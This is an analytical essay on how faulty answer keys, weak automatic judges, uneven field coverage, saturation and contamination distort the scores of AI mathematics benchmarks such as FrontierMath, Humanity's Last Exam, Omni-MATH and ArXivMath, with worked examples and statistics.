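Epoch AI reports that models rank similarly on versions 1 and 2 of FrontierMath, but all score higher on version 2. Claude Fable 5 came first on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and scored 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

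If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would mean that it solved 87% of the sound problems. But models probably matched the key on some faulty problems, for example by guessing a condition that the author had left out. About 166 of the 290 private problems were sound, and models had already got credit for 165 by October 2025. These older models are unlikely to have solved every sound problem but one.

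Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. These scores correspond to 17 of 48 private problems and 29 or 30 of 41, a gain of at least 12 problems. Epoch AI had corrected only 12, so the corrections could explain a gain of that size only if the model had failed all of them before and solved all of them afterwards. Some of the rise more likely came from luck between runs or different test settings.

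Digital Applied also infers from the stable rankings that the errors affected all models about equally. This may be roughly true of the whole set, but the two January repairs helped only OpenAI's newest models. A faulty problem lowers a model's score only if the model could have solved the sound version, so errors tend to make the strongest models' lead look smaller.

Errors also make it harder to compare parts of a benchmark. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. Each faulty problem among the 20 withheld can change the score on that set by 5 percentage points, so an uneven spread of errors could create or hide such a gap.

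### Errors that reviewers overlook

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of bad items that the reviewer recognises as bad. If reviewers raise no false alarms, then

observed error rate = true error rate × sensitivity

If FrontierMath's observed error rate was 7% and its true error rate is 42%, review caught one in six of the flawed problems. If the observed rate was instead 1 problem in 20, review caught 12% of them.

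These figures probably understate how well the reviewers did, because the two reviews may have counted different defects. The 7% covers fatal ambiguities and faults in keys or scripts, while some of the 2026 corrections may have clarified wording that the earlier reviewers had noticed and accepted. If only half of the 147 problems would have counted as errors under the older definition, the comparable rate is 21% and the sensitivity is one in three. But Epoch AI had already repaired some errors before the audit, and the auditors may have missed others, both of which would lower the sensitivity.

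Still, the reviewers apparently missed most of the errors, which is not surprising for problems that can take a specialist days to solve. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, so Epoch AI could compare their answers with the answer keys.

A larger sample would not have helped. Reviewers who catch one error in six would find about seven bad problems in a random 100, and the 95% interval for seven in 100 ends near 14%, far below 42%. This is what an observed rate implies at different sensitivities:

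| Observed error rate | Reviewers catch 90% | Two thirds | One third | One sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 7% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 21% | 42% |

The first row applies to EternalMath's audit. Its experts solved each item before seeing the answer key, so they probably caught more errors than reviewers who read a supplied solution would have, but nobody measured the difference.

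A team can measure reviewers' sensitivity by planting errors. If it alters ten sound items and the reviewers spot six, their sensitivity is about 60%, at least for errors like the planted ones. The team can also have two people review the same items independently. Suppose one finds 12 bad items, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer caught six of the first one's 12, which suggests a sensitivity of about 50%, and the first caught six of the second one's 10, which suggests about 60%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 bad items. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for both reviewers to spot.

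### Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which has nearly 1,000 contributors. Outside experts first judged whether each question, answer key and reference solution was sound. Several models then each tried the question eight times. The team's own experts kept a question unchanged only if they had positive evidence that both the wording and the key were right. Neither a lack of known errors nor agreement among the models was enough.

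In the next stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs for the faulty questions, correcting the statement first, then the solution, then the answer. Models also proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as written | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
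| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Not all of the 73% were necessarily bad questions. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the reference solution, which doesn't affect scores. An uncertain question may be sound but need a rarer specialist to check it, or depend on a point that experts dispute.

The scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a faulty statement or key. Repairing those questions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38 points on them and by 10 points on the whole set. If nothing else changed, they make up about 26% of the questions tested. Estimates from the other models' scores range from 24% to 29%.

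#### Wrong keys in mathematics

Among the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that did not pass as written, more than 92% of the mathematics problem statements were valid, but only 59.6% of the answer keys were valid and 36.8% were wrong. In physics, only 30% of the problem statements passed, and the experts labelled most of the others uncertain. Mathematicians can usually determine whether an answer is right, so fewer mathematics items were labelled uncertain and more were labelled wrong. If mathematics questions failed the first stage as often as questions in other subjects, about 27% of all the mathematics answer keys in the benchmark were wrong.

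One of them concerned the dimension of H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)), a space from algebraic geometry. In elementary terms, this is the number of free choices in picking linear expressions f₀, …, fₙ in the variables x₀, …, xₙ so that x₀f₀ + … + xₙfₙ = 0. If aᵢⱼ is the coefficient of xⱼ in fᵢ, the sum is zero exactly when aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ for all i and j, which makes each aᵢᵢ zero. That leaves one free number for each pair of different indices, or n(n + 1)/2 in all. The original answer key had a different formula that looked plausible, but trying small values of n showed that it was wrong.

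#### Why the faulty questions turned out to be easy

These are the scores of five of the models, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Faulty questions, original | Same questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 43 | 14 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 36 | 8 | 47 |
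| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

After the repair, every model did better on these questions than on the full set. This is most likely because Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so easy questions could get in only if something was wrong with them.

The repairs may also have contributed, because the repair model was given earlier model responses and some of the new answer keys may therefore favour the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by telling the model to leave the answer blank when unsure and having people make the final decision. They work at Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its rivals on the whole set.

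After the repairs, the models ranked in the same order on the whole set, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

Zhai and colleagues also asked whether a model's stated confidence can help identify faulty questions. The models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after they repaired faulty statements. Low confidence is therefore a weak sign that any single question is faulty, but a team could use it to decide which questions to read first. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions, because much of the model's apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys.

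### Omni-MATH

A model can also lose points because the scorer fails. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, examined both sources of error in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems from contest pages and a problem-solving forum. One mathematician read every problem statement twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), often only to fix the typesetting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary scoring:

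- 115 ask for a proof, although the key holds only a short phrase such as "Proven".
- 61 come from contest problems with a picture, which was usually missing.
- 54 ask for an estimate.
- 25 are empty, duplicated, contain their own solution or are otherwise unusable.

One estimation problem asks how many numbers up to a million can be written as a × b with a ≤ b ≤ 4a/3. The exact count is 130,348, and GPT-5 answered 143,498. The contest deducts points in proportion to the relative error, so this answer earns 18.44 points, but the judge compared the two numbers and gave no points. In 61 cases a picture was missing, and in 28 of them GPT-5 said it lacked the information to answer. This was the right response, but one judge marked all 28 wrong and the other marked 27 wrong.

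Errors of this kind can also raise a score. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement from a particular November 2023 contest. The problem can't be solved without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the correct answer, 22, possibly because it had seen the papers in training.

#### The judge's mistakes

The team then tested five models on the remaining 4,181 problems and scored the responses twice, once with Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to grade responses, and once with GPT-5 mini.

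| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first when a different judge grades the same responses. Its score differs between the judges by about 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter.

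To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the problem or key was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it didn't recognise two forms of the same answer. In one case, the key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and the response gave the equivalent n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. A judge must do some mathematics to see that the two are equal for every n, and harder problems tend to have answers of this sort.

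The mathematicians also found 14 faults in the dataset among the 100 disagreements, 11 of them in the answer keys. Ballon and colleagues had read every statement but had not revised the keys, because some problems had no reliable answer to check against. If the other disagreements are similar, about 47 problems still have a fault, or roughly 1% of the cleaned set. This is a minimum, because a wrong key that led both judges to the same verdict would not appear among the disagreements.

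One such problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17, and there are infinitely many others. The reference solution finds the smallest pairs and then treats them as the only ones. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which had been instructed to trust the key, marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it mistakenly treated the answer as equivalent to the key. The weaker judge's error cancelled the error in the key, so a better judge doesn't always give more accurate scores when keys are wrong.

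### School mathematics

Easier benchmarks have different errors from the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answer keys were the main problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised parts of fifteen benchmarks, six of them in school mathematics. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Of the 1,312 questions in the six mathematics sets, they removed 76 as badly written and corrected the keys of seven. Most people can do the arithmetic in a school problem, but it is easy to word one carelessly.

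One GSM8K problem contradicts itself, with ten stalls holding 20 cows each before a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". A high-school problem is about a curve but omits the equations that define it. One problem in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, has a wrong answer key. Someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and 28 cookies in total, and the question is how many bags there are. The key is 2, the number of cookies per bag, instead of 14.

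For most of the fifteen benchmarks, flawed questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. In GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of flawed questions was larger than the reported error rates of leading models. Vendrow and colleagues state that 5% of GSM8K questions are flawed, but their counts give 9%. Either way, models must have matched the answer key on some flawed questions, by reading them as the writer intended or by remembering them. Vendrow and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound because nobody reviewed the questions on which every model matched the key.

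### How each kind of error changes the scores

Changing the judge altered the model rankings on Omni-MATH, but correcting the questions left the overall rankings on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam largely unchanged. The table combines these cases with the faults that earlier audits found in proof grading and formal statements. The effects on rankings are tendencies, because few studies have measured them for one kind of error at a time.

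| Error | Effect on scores | Effect on the order of models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete key | Lowers them, except for a model that makes the same mistake | Hides part of the strong models' lead | Four pairs listed out of infinitely many |
| Missing or contradictory condition | Usually lowers them | Favours models that guess the writer's intention or remember the problem | Ten stalls that become twenty |
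| Missing picture | Lowers them | Penalises models that admit they can't answer | A perimeter problem without its figure |
| Proof or estimate compared with a fixed answer | Lowers them | Depends on how each model words its final answer | The count of numbers up to a million |
| Answer available without solving the problem | Raises them | Favours models that have seen the source | The contest question with the answer 22 |
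| Judge rejects equivalent answers | Lowers them | Can change first place | Gemini 3 Pro on Omni-MATH |
| Judge accepts faulty proofs | Raises them | Can change first place | Gemini 3.1 grading its own proofs on LemmaBench |
| False formal statement | Lowers them | Hides part of the strong provers' lead | Subtraction that stops at zero in Lean |
| Formal statement that is too weak | Raises them | Brings weak provers closer to strong ones | Assumptions that contradict each other |

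### Have machine-made benchmarks had audits like these?

People wrote the problems in all of these sets, although GPT-4o reformatted some of Omni-MATH's. The teams that built machine-made benchmarks have done most of the checking of them so far, as with RealMath, ArXivMath and EternalMath. The software audit of Lean benchmarks covered every statement but did not check whether each one matched its English version. No outside group appears to have worked out every answer in a machine-made mathematics benchmark from scratch.

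Problem sets that a pipeline generates from papers could have a higher or lower error rate than FrontierMath's 42%, and their errors would probably be of a different kind. FrontierMath's problem writers had to invent each problem and compute a new answer, with many chances for a slip, while a pipeline can copy an answer the paper has already proved. But a pipeline can also leave out a condition from the paper's result, which a specialist writing about their own subject is less likely to do.

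Model scores give some evidence about whether the answer keys are correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, given only the question text, reached the recorded answer on about 55 of the 57 ArXivMath questions from August 2026. This is good evidence that those keys are right, though it is weaker where the answer is guessable or where the model and the paper rely on the same false result. Fable 5's score of 87% on the new FrontierMath supports that benchmark's keys in the same way, but less so if Epoch AI used similar models to correct them. The best model solved only about half of the EternalMath items, so the keys for the other half have no such support.

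## Do generated benchmarks cover the fields of mathematics evenly?

A benchmark's scores measure performance only on the mathematics it contains, even if every answer key is right. A pipeline that needs checkable answers has to skip most theorems, and it skips far more in some fields than in others.

### Which fields yield items

The mix of mathematics papers on arXiv, by field, gives a baseline. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), a study of the age of cited papers, lists the number of arXiv papers in each category. Its mathematics categories, including mathematical physics, total 502,880 papers. The table compares the mix of fields in these papers with the mix in three machine-made benchmarks and in SOOHAK, which mathematicians wrote by hand.

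| Field | arXiv papers | RealMath | SOOHAK | EternalMath's source papers | LemmaBench, first edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equations (PDEs) | 9.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| Combinatorics | 8.4% | 28.9% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Number theory | 6.0% | 10.2% | 23.6% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

The comparison is rough because SOOHAK and EternalMath use the Mathematics Subject Classification, which draws the borders between fields differently from arXiv.

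RealMath shows the effect of the answer requirement most clearly, because Zhang and colleagues ran their pipeline on whole months of mathematics papers. If those months had the usual mix of fields, a combinatorics paper yielded about 28 times as many items as a PDE paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the skew to constructive statements being abundant in some fields. Combinatorics papers often count things, while PDE papers mostly prove that a solution exists, is unique or stays within some bound. For example, the first paper in the PDE listing of *Authors and titles for December 2025* (2025) is about a weak maximum principle, which states roughly that a solution is nowhere larger than its largest value on the edge of the region. This is an inequality, so it leaves nothing to compute.

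SOOHAK has the same gap in PDEs, so the final-answer format seems to exclude them whether a person or a machine writes the questions. However, SOOHAK's contributors also favoured their own subjects, which may explain part of the gap.

EternalMath looks much more even. Its share of PDEs is close to arXiv's in December 2025, when 611 of the 5,171 entries (11.8%) in the full mathematics listing appeared under PDEs. Logic makes up 1.6% of EternalMath and 1.8% of arXiv. But Ma and colleagues' table describes the roughly 400 papers they selected before the pipeline wrote its templates, so it wouldn't show if many PDE papers yielded no usable template.

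The choice of papers also skews the mix of fields. Probability makes up 1.8% of EternalMath's sources but 7.3% of arXiv, while group theory makes up 7.0% of the sources but 2.6% of arXiv. The preference for leading journals may explain part of this. According to *Topical Bias in Generalist Mathematics Journals* (2010), group theory accounted for 2.63% of all mathematics papers from 2000 to 2009, but 6.49% of those in one generalist journal.

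Ma and colleagues also report that EternalMath covers 91% of the classification's top-level categories, compared with 48% for the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. This breadth is an advantage of drawing on papers, but Ma and colleagues count a category as covered even if it has only one problem.

PDEs reappear in benchmarks that ask for proofs, such as LemmaBench. This format also yields far more items, because a week of arXiv papers contains hundreds of lemmas. But the first edition's 376 lemmas came from only 37 papers, which Peyronnet and colleagues chose partly at random and partly by hand. Each field's share therefore depends on how often particular authors use the word "lemma". One category theory paper supplied 22 lemmas, while two number theory papers supplied one each. No lemmas came from algebraic geometry, one of arXiv's largest fields.

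The form of a benchmark's items can change its mix of fields even when the source stays the same. Dekoninck and colleagues draw all three of their benchmarks from new arXiv papers, but the largest field is different in each. In the editions from August to October 2026, geometry and topology (including algebraic geometry) made up 30.6% of ArXivMath, analysis made up 25.8% of BrokenArXiv, and combinatorics made up 50.9% of ArXivLean. ArXivLean favours short statements whose definitions are already in Lean's library, and many statements about graphs and finite sets are of this kind.

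Formal collections written for other purposes also cover mathematics unevenly. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of conjectures and related results in Lean, 4,689 of 7,559 statements are tagged as number theory. Almost half of all statements come from the problems of Paul Erdős.

### What a checkable answer leaves out

The requirement also favors some results over others within each field. One theorem that Zhang and colleagues rejected implies, in the case of the plane, that any convex shape can be stretched or sheared until its perimeter squared, divided by its area, is at most 12√3 (about 20.8), the value for an equilateral triangle. For example, this ratio is about 408 for a 100 by 1 rectangle, but stretching the rectangle into a square reduces it to 16. The theorem only establishes that a suitable transformation exists, so a question based on it has no single object to ask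 for. A pipeline could instead ask for the smallest bound that works for every shape, but a solver could then get full credit by guessing that the triangle is the worst case, without proving it.

Zhang and colleagues give as the extreme case "P ≠ NP", the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists would guess that it is true, so asking whether it is true would test almost nothing, and all of the interest is in the proof.

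Classification theorems similarly lose their content when a pipeline turns them into questions. Such a theorem lists every object of some kind, and the hard part is proving that the list is complete. A pipeline can generate the question "How many regular convex polyhedra are there?", but a model may answer "five" from memory without being able to prove that there are no others.

Work that introduces new definitions or a new framework has no answer, and its value becomes clear only when other mathematicians use it. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't test whether a model can make conjectures or explain ideas.

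Theorems with long proofs can become benchmark items, but they contribute little to the scores. The March 2026 edition of ArXivLean included a theorem about Cayley graphs, which are networks built from the elements of a group. The theorem says that every sufficiently large connected Cayley graph with enough links per point has a closed route that visits every point exactly once. The proof takes up nearly all of the 17-page source paper, and no model came close to a convincing sketch of it. In the same edition, five models proved the easier half of another paper's main theorem. A benchmark built this way mostly separates models by how well they prove results with short proofs.

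### Filling a gap by hand

Problems on differential equations can have checkable answers if the benchmark accepts approximations. *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 211 problems that students and instructors of a Harvard graduate course in applied mathematics wrote or adapted from textbooks. One of them involves the equation εy″ − xy′ + x³y = 0 for x between 0 and 1, where ε is very small, y(0) = A and y(1) = B.

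Dropping the tiny first term leaves y′ = x²y, which gives y = A·e^(x³/3). At x = 1 this equals A·e^(1/3), which is generally not B, so the true solution has to turn sharply just before it reaches 1. Adding a correction for this thin layer gives

y ≈ A·e^(x³/3) + (B − A·e^(1/3))·e^(−(1−x)/ε)

With A = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the solution climbs to about 1.34 and then falls back to 1 in the last few hundredths. A computer can solve the original equation numerically and compare the two curves. Students had to submit a notebook with this check for every problem.

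Each student had to write at least one problem a week that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't solve. Other students then checked the solutions, and in the final oral exam each student had to answer questions about a problem they had submitted. Some early problems required an expansion without specifying the number of terms, so they had several right answers, a fault that is also common in generated items.

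The scorer could also reject correct responses, because it compares the response with the key after giving every variable a random value between 1 and 2, even though ε is supposed to be tiny. Replacing the last factor in the formula above with e^(−(1−x²)/(2ε)) gives an equally good approximation when ε is small. But at x = ε = 1.5 and A = B = 1, the two formulas give 2.53 and 2.48, so a scorer with a tight tolerance would reject a correct response.

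*HARDMath2* fills only part of the gap in PDE coverage. Its PDE problems still require a formula as the answer, so they leave out the existence and uniqueness results that make up much of the field.

### Why a score for one field is weak evidence

If a benchmark has 12 items in a field and a model gets 9 right, its score is 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval (see the section on sampled review) runs from about 43% to 95%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take nearly 300 items in that field alone.

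In the results of Roggeveen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% overall and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 4.2%. On nonlinear ordinary differential equations, however, GPT-4o scored higher, with 28.6% against 14.3%. These percentages match two and one correct answers out of seven, so the reversal is probably due to a single problem.

The more fields a benchmark covers, the more likely a model is to score low in at least one by chance. If a model's true success rate is 75% in each of 20 fields, and each field has 12 problems, its chance of scoring 50% or less in a given field is 5.4%. The chance of this happening in at least one field is 1 − 0.946²⁰, or about 67%. A report on this model would probably call it weak in a field where it is as strong as in the others.

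Even scores on whole editions are not very precise. Dekoninck and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.0% on the August ArXivMath questions, with an interval from 76.9% to 95.0%. If those 57 questions were divided among ten fields, each field would have about six.

#### The same filter removes different things

More items would not make the fields comparable if the pipeline has filtered them by difficulty. EternalMath drops every item that all five of its test models solve. This invented example has two fields with 100 sound candidates each, and the model under test is one of the five:

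| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the tested model solves | 80 | 40 |
| Candidates all five models solve, which the filter removes | 72 | 10 |
| Items left | 28 | 90 |
| Items left that the tested model solves | 8 (29%) | 30 (33%) |

The model is twice as good in field A, but it scores slightly worse there on the benchmark. The filter has also left field B with three times as many items, so field B has more weight in the total score. Ma and colleagues state that their difficulty tiers depend on current models and will need recalibrating. The tiers also need recalibrating field by field, since most of the models can fail an item because its field is underrepresented in training data, even if a specialist would find it routine.

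### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Defenders of generated benchmarks can argue that uneven coverage doesn't matter much in practice. Dekoninck and colleagues compared 28 models' scores on ArXivMath and on FrontierMath Tier 4, which experts wrote, and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. They conclude that the biases of model-written questions don't significantly affect the results.

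This is good evidence that ArXivMath measures something real. A benchmark full of unanswerable questions, or one that strongly favoured the company whose model wrote it, would be unlikely to agree so well with an expert-written one. Given the number of models, the true correlation is probably between 0.89 and 0.98, though this range is calculated as if related models were independent.

But the figure comes from models that differ greatly in strength, and newer models tend to do better on every test. If their Tier 4 scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 8 points when ArXivMath is used to predict Tier 4. The same error would lower the correlation to about 0.6 among leading models whose scores vary only a quarter as much, and these are the models most leaderboard readers want to compare.

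Another check by Dekoninck and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They hid a model's score on one of their arXiv benchmarks and predicted it from the model's other results. Over 258 cases, the predictions were off by 5.5 points on average, and they advise caution when comparing models with similar scores.

The correlation doesn't reveal the error rate, because subtracting 10 points from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Models ranked similarly on FrontierMath before and after Epoch AI corrected it. The correlation doesn't measure coverage either, since two benchmarks with no field in common could correlate at 0.95 if strong models are better at everything. A model with an unusual weakness in PDEs could lose few points on either benchmark, and their agreement would hide the weakness.

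### Reviewers who know the field

Field scores also depend on who checked the items. A BrokenArXiv item from February 2026 comes from a paper on set theory without the axiom of choice, an axiom most mathematicians accept. The paper studies the claim that every set of points contains a convex part that can't be enlarged within the set. In the plane, this claim is equivalent to countable choice for real numbers, a weak form of the axiom. In three dimensions, it is equivalent to another principle, uniformisation. The problem is to prove that the claim is equivalent to countable choice in every dimension.

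The item's statement is false only because uniformisation is strictly stronger than countable choice. A set theorist knows this, but a reviewer from another field can only confirm that the item matches the paper. The models' answers wouldn't have helped such a reviewer, because every model failed the item. Most proved the case of the plane and treated the other dimensions as following from it.

Few teams have a specialist for every field. One MathArena reviewer, in a published analysis of the question about holes in shapes made of squares, writes that they are not an expert in the subfield. Peyronnet and colleagues had experts from different fields check 44 proofs from an edition whose lemmas came from 19 arXiv categories, or just over two proofs per category. For SOOHAK, Son and colleagues let only two people see the submissions, to prevent leaks. These two compared model-written solutions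 with the contributors' own and asked the contributor when the solutions disagreed, which led to 87 corrections. A reviewer of a generated item could write to the source paper's authors, but no published pipeline includes this step.

When a team has no specialist in a field, it can be strict or lenient about doubtful questions. The MathArena reviewers remove them, which makes the answer keys more reliable but leaves fewer questions in the fields the team knows least. A lenient team keeps them, including those with errors. Suppose two fields have 100 items each, ten of them bad. Specialists in the first field find eight of the ten, which leaves 2 bad items among 92, or 2.2%. Non-specialists in the second find three, which leaves 7 among 97, or 7.2%. Models will then score lower in the second field, which will look harder than it is. The second field will also look cleaner in the review log,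 which will list three errors there and eight in the first.

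## When and why do generated benchmarks go stale?

A benchmark goes stale when its scores no longer help anyone compare current models. This can happen even if every item is sound, as it did with contest problems. The first version of the platform that Dekoninck and colleagues now run, described in *MathArena* (2025), tested models on newly held competitions so that they could not have trained on the problems. This dealt with contamination, but the contests did not get harder as models improved, because organisers write them for the same kind of student each year. GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament, and 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad had scored just under 5% on that year's proofs. The top score has since reached 80% even on Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that four leading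 models failed on every attempt in August 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues retired all of these sets and turned to research papers.

### Saturation

The first research benchmarks also went stale quickly. When MathArena introduced BrokenArXiv in March 2026, it was the platform's hardest test, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on that month's edition. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated it. ArXivMath's early questions came from abstracts, and new results are not always hard to find.

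The August 2026 revision therefore favours questions that someone had posed in print and left open. This is evidence of difficulty that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Because there are too few such questions, the pipeline also accepts others that took a substantial new result to answer. These are the scores on the first three revised editions of ArXivMath:

| Model | August | September | October |
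|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

The best models thus nearly saturated the revised benchmark from its first month, although it still separates the weaker models well. The published interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's August score runs from 91.7% to 101.3%, which extends past the maximum possible score. The three editions have 157 questions in total, so a future model that solves 95% would miss about eight and one that solves 98% would miss about three. The standard error of that five-question difference is about three questions.

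Raw scores from before and after August are not comparable because Dekoninck and colleagues changed the questions, tools and scoring at the same time. To compare models across the change, they use item response theory to predict a model's score on questions it has not attempted. They estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on the current research benchmarks, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6%.

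Peyronnet and colleagues report a similar climb on LemmaBench, from 10–15% to 40.8% in about nine months. Changes to the benchmark probably explain part of this rise, since GPT-5, nominally the same model, scored 12.3% on the first edition and 29.6% on the second. Between the two editions, the team started discarding lemmas whose extracted assumptions still referred to something outside the item. Removing items that nobody could solve as printed raises every score. The team also started dropping lemmas that only restate known results, which should have made the second edition harder.

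GPT-5.2 had the top score on EternalMath at release, 49.4%. Several generations of models have appeared since, and results on the other two benchmarks suggest that a current model would score much higher. How much higher also depends on how many of the hard items have wrong answer keys.

### Contamination

Each ArXivMath edition leaves the active suite after three months. Retired editions stay public, so companies can train on them, and Dekoninck and colleagues use the old results only to estimate models' abilities.

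*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) showed that the ban on internet access matters a great deal. It took 40 research problems that people or AI systems had solved during 2026 and gave seven models three hours each to solve them again in Lean. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 7 of the 40 without any search tool and 27 with live web access. Across all models, 167 of the 181 successes with web access came from attempts that had opened a page containing the solution. On Erdős Problem 152, a typical case, all 28 attempts without live web access failed, while 11 of 14 with it succeeded, each after opening the problem's web page or its forum thread, which links to a formal proof.

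Blocking internet access does not prevent contamination through the training data. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues compare a model's scores on editions from before and after its release, and find them almost always very consistent. This rules out large effects but not small ones. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions and can solve 80% of all questions without memorisation. Memorisation then raises its score by only 2 points, because it would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. With 50 questions per edition, the standard error of the difference between two editions is about 8 points, so a single model's scores could not reveal such a leak, although a consistent pattern over dozens of models might.

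In the table above, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 18.5 points from September to October, while none of the other four models fell by more than 7. Having seen the older papers in training could have caused this pattern. But the drop is only about 2.2 standard errors, and it is the largest of several that one could pick out of the table, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

A company can also prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing its questions. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their own pipelines on older papers and produced almost 6,000 questions with answers. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's responses to these questions. Its score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. Some of the gain presumably comes from better mathematics, but some may come from familiarity with how a language model alters a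 true statement to make it false, which would be of no use outside the test.

### Solvers stronger than the writer

The model that writes the questions also judges whether they are complete and hard to guess, so a stronger solver may find a shortcut or a case that it missed. Suppose a pipeline asks how many solutions x² = 1 has among the remainders modulo a prime p, and records the answer 2. This is right for odd primes, but for p = 2 there is only one solution. A solver that gives both cases may be marked wrong, while one that overlooks p = 2 and answers "2" is marked right. A benchmark with many such items would rank the two models in the wrong order.

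Checkers also go stale. For example, GPT-5.2 rejected correct Lean translations by newer models. As scores rise, bad items make up a growing share of the remaining failures, as the formula in the section on sampled review implies.

The August edition of ArXivMath seems to be an exception. GPT-6.1 Sol presented all of its incorrect August answers as guesses, and GPT-6 Astra did the same with its 13 incorrect answers. A model that is right where the answer key is wrong would usually have an argument for its answer and wouldn't call it a guess, so these failures probably reflect real limits of the models. A maintainer with little time could start by checking the failures in which a strong model was confident.

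The three sets of 65 unreviewed questions, from the section on automatic checks, also limit how many keys can be wrong when no person reads the items. GPT-6.1 Sol answered each question twice. If it disagrees with a wrong key, it normally loses both attempts, so half the number of failed attempts is roughly the most wrong keys there can be:

| Questions written by | GPT-6.1 Sol's score | Failed attempts out of 130 | Most wrong keys it can have contradicted |
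|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 9 | 4 of 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.0% | 13 | 6 of 65 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.2% | 14 | 7 of 65 |

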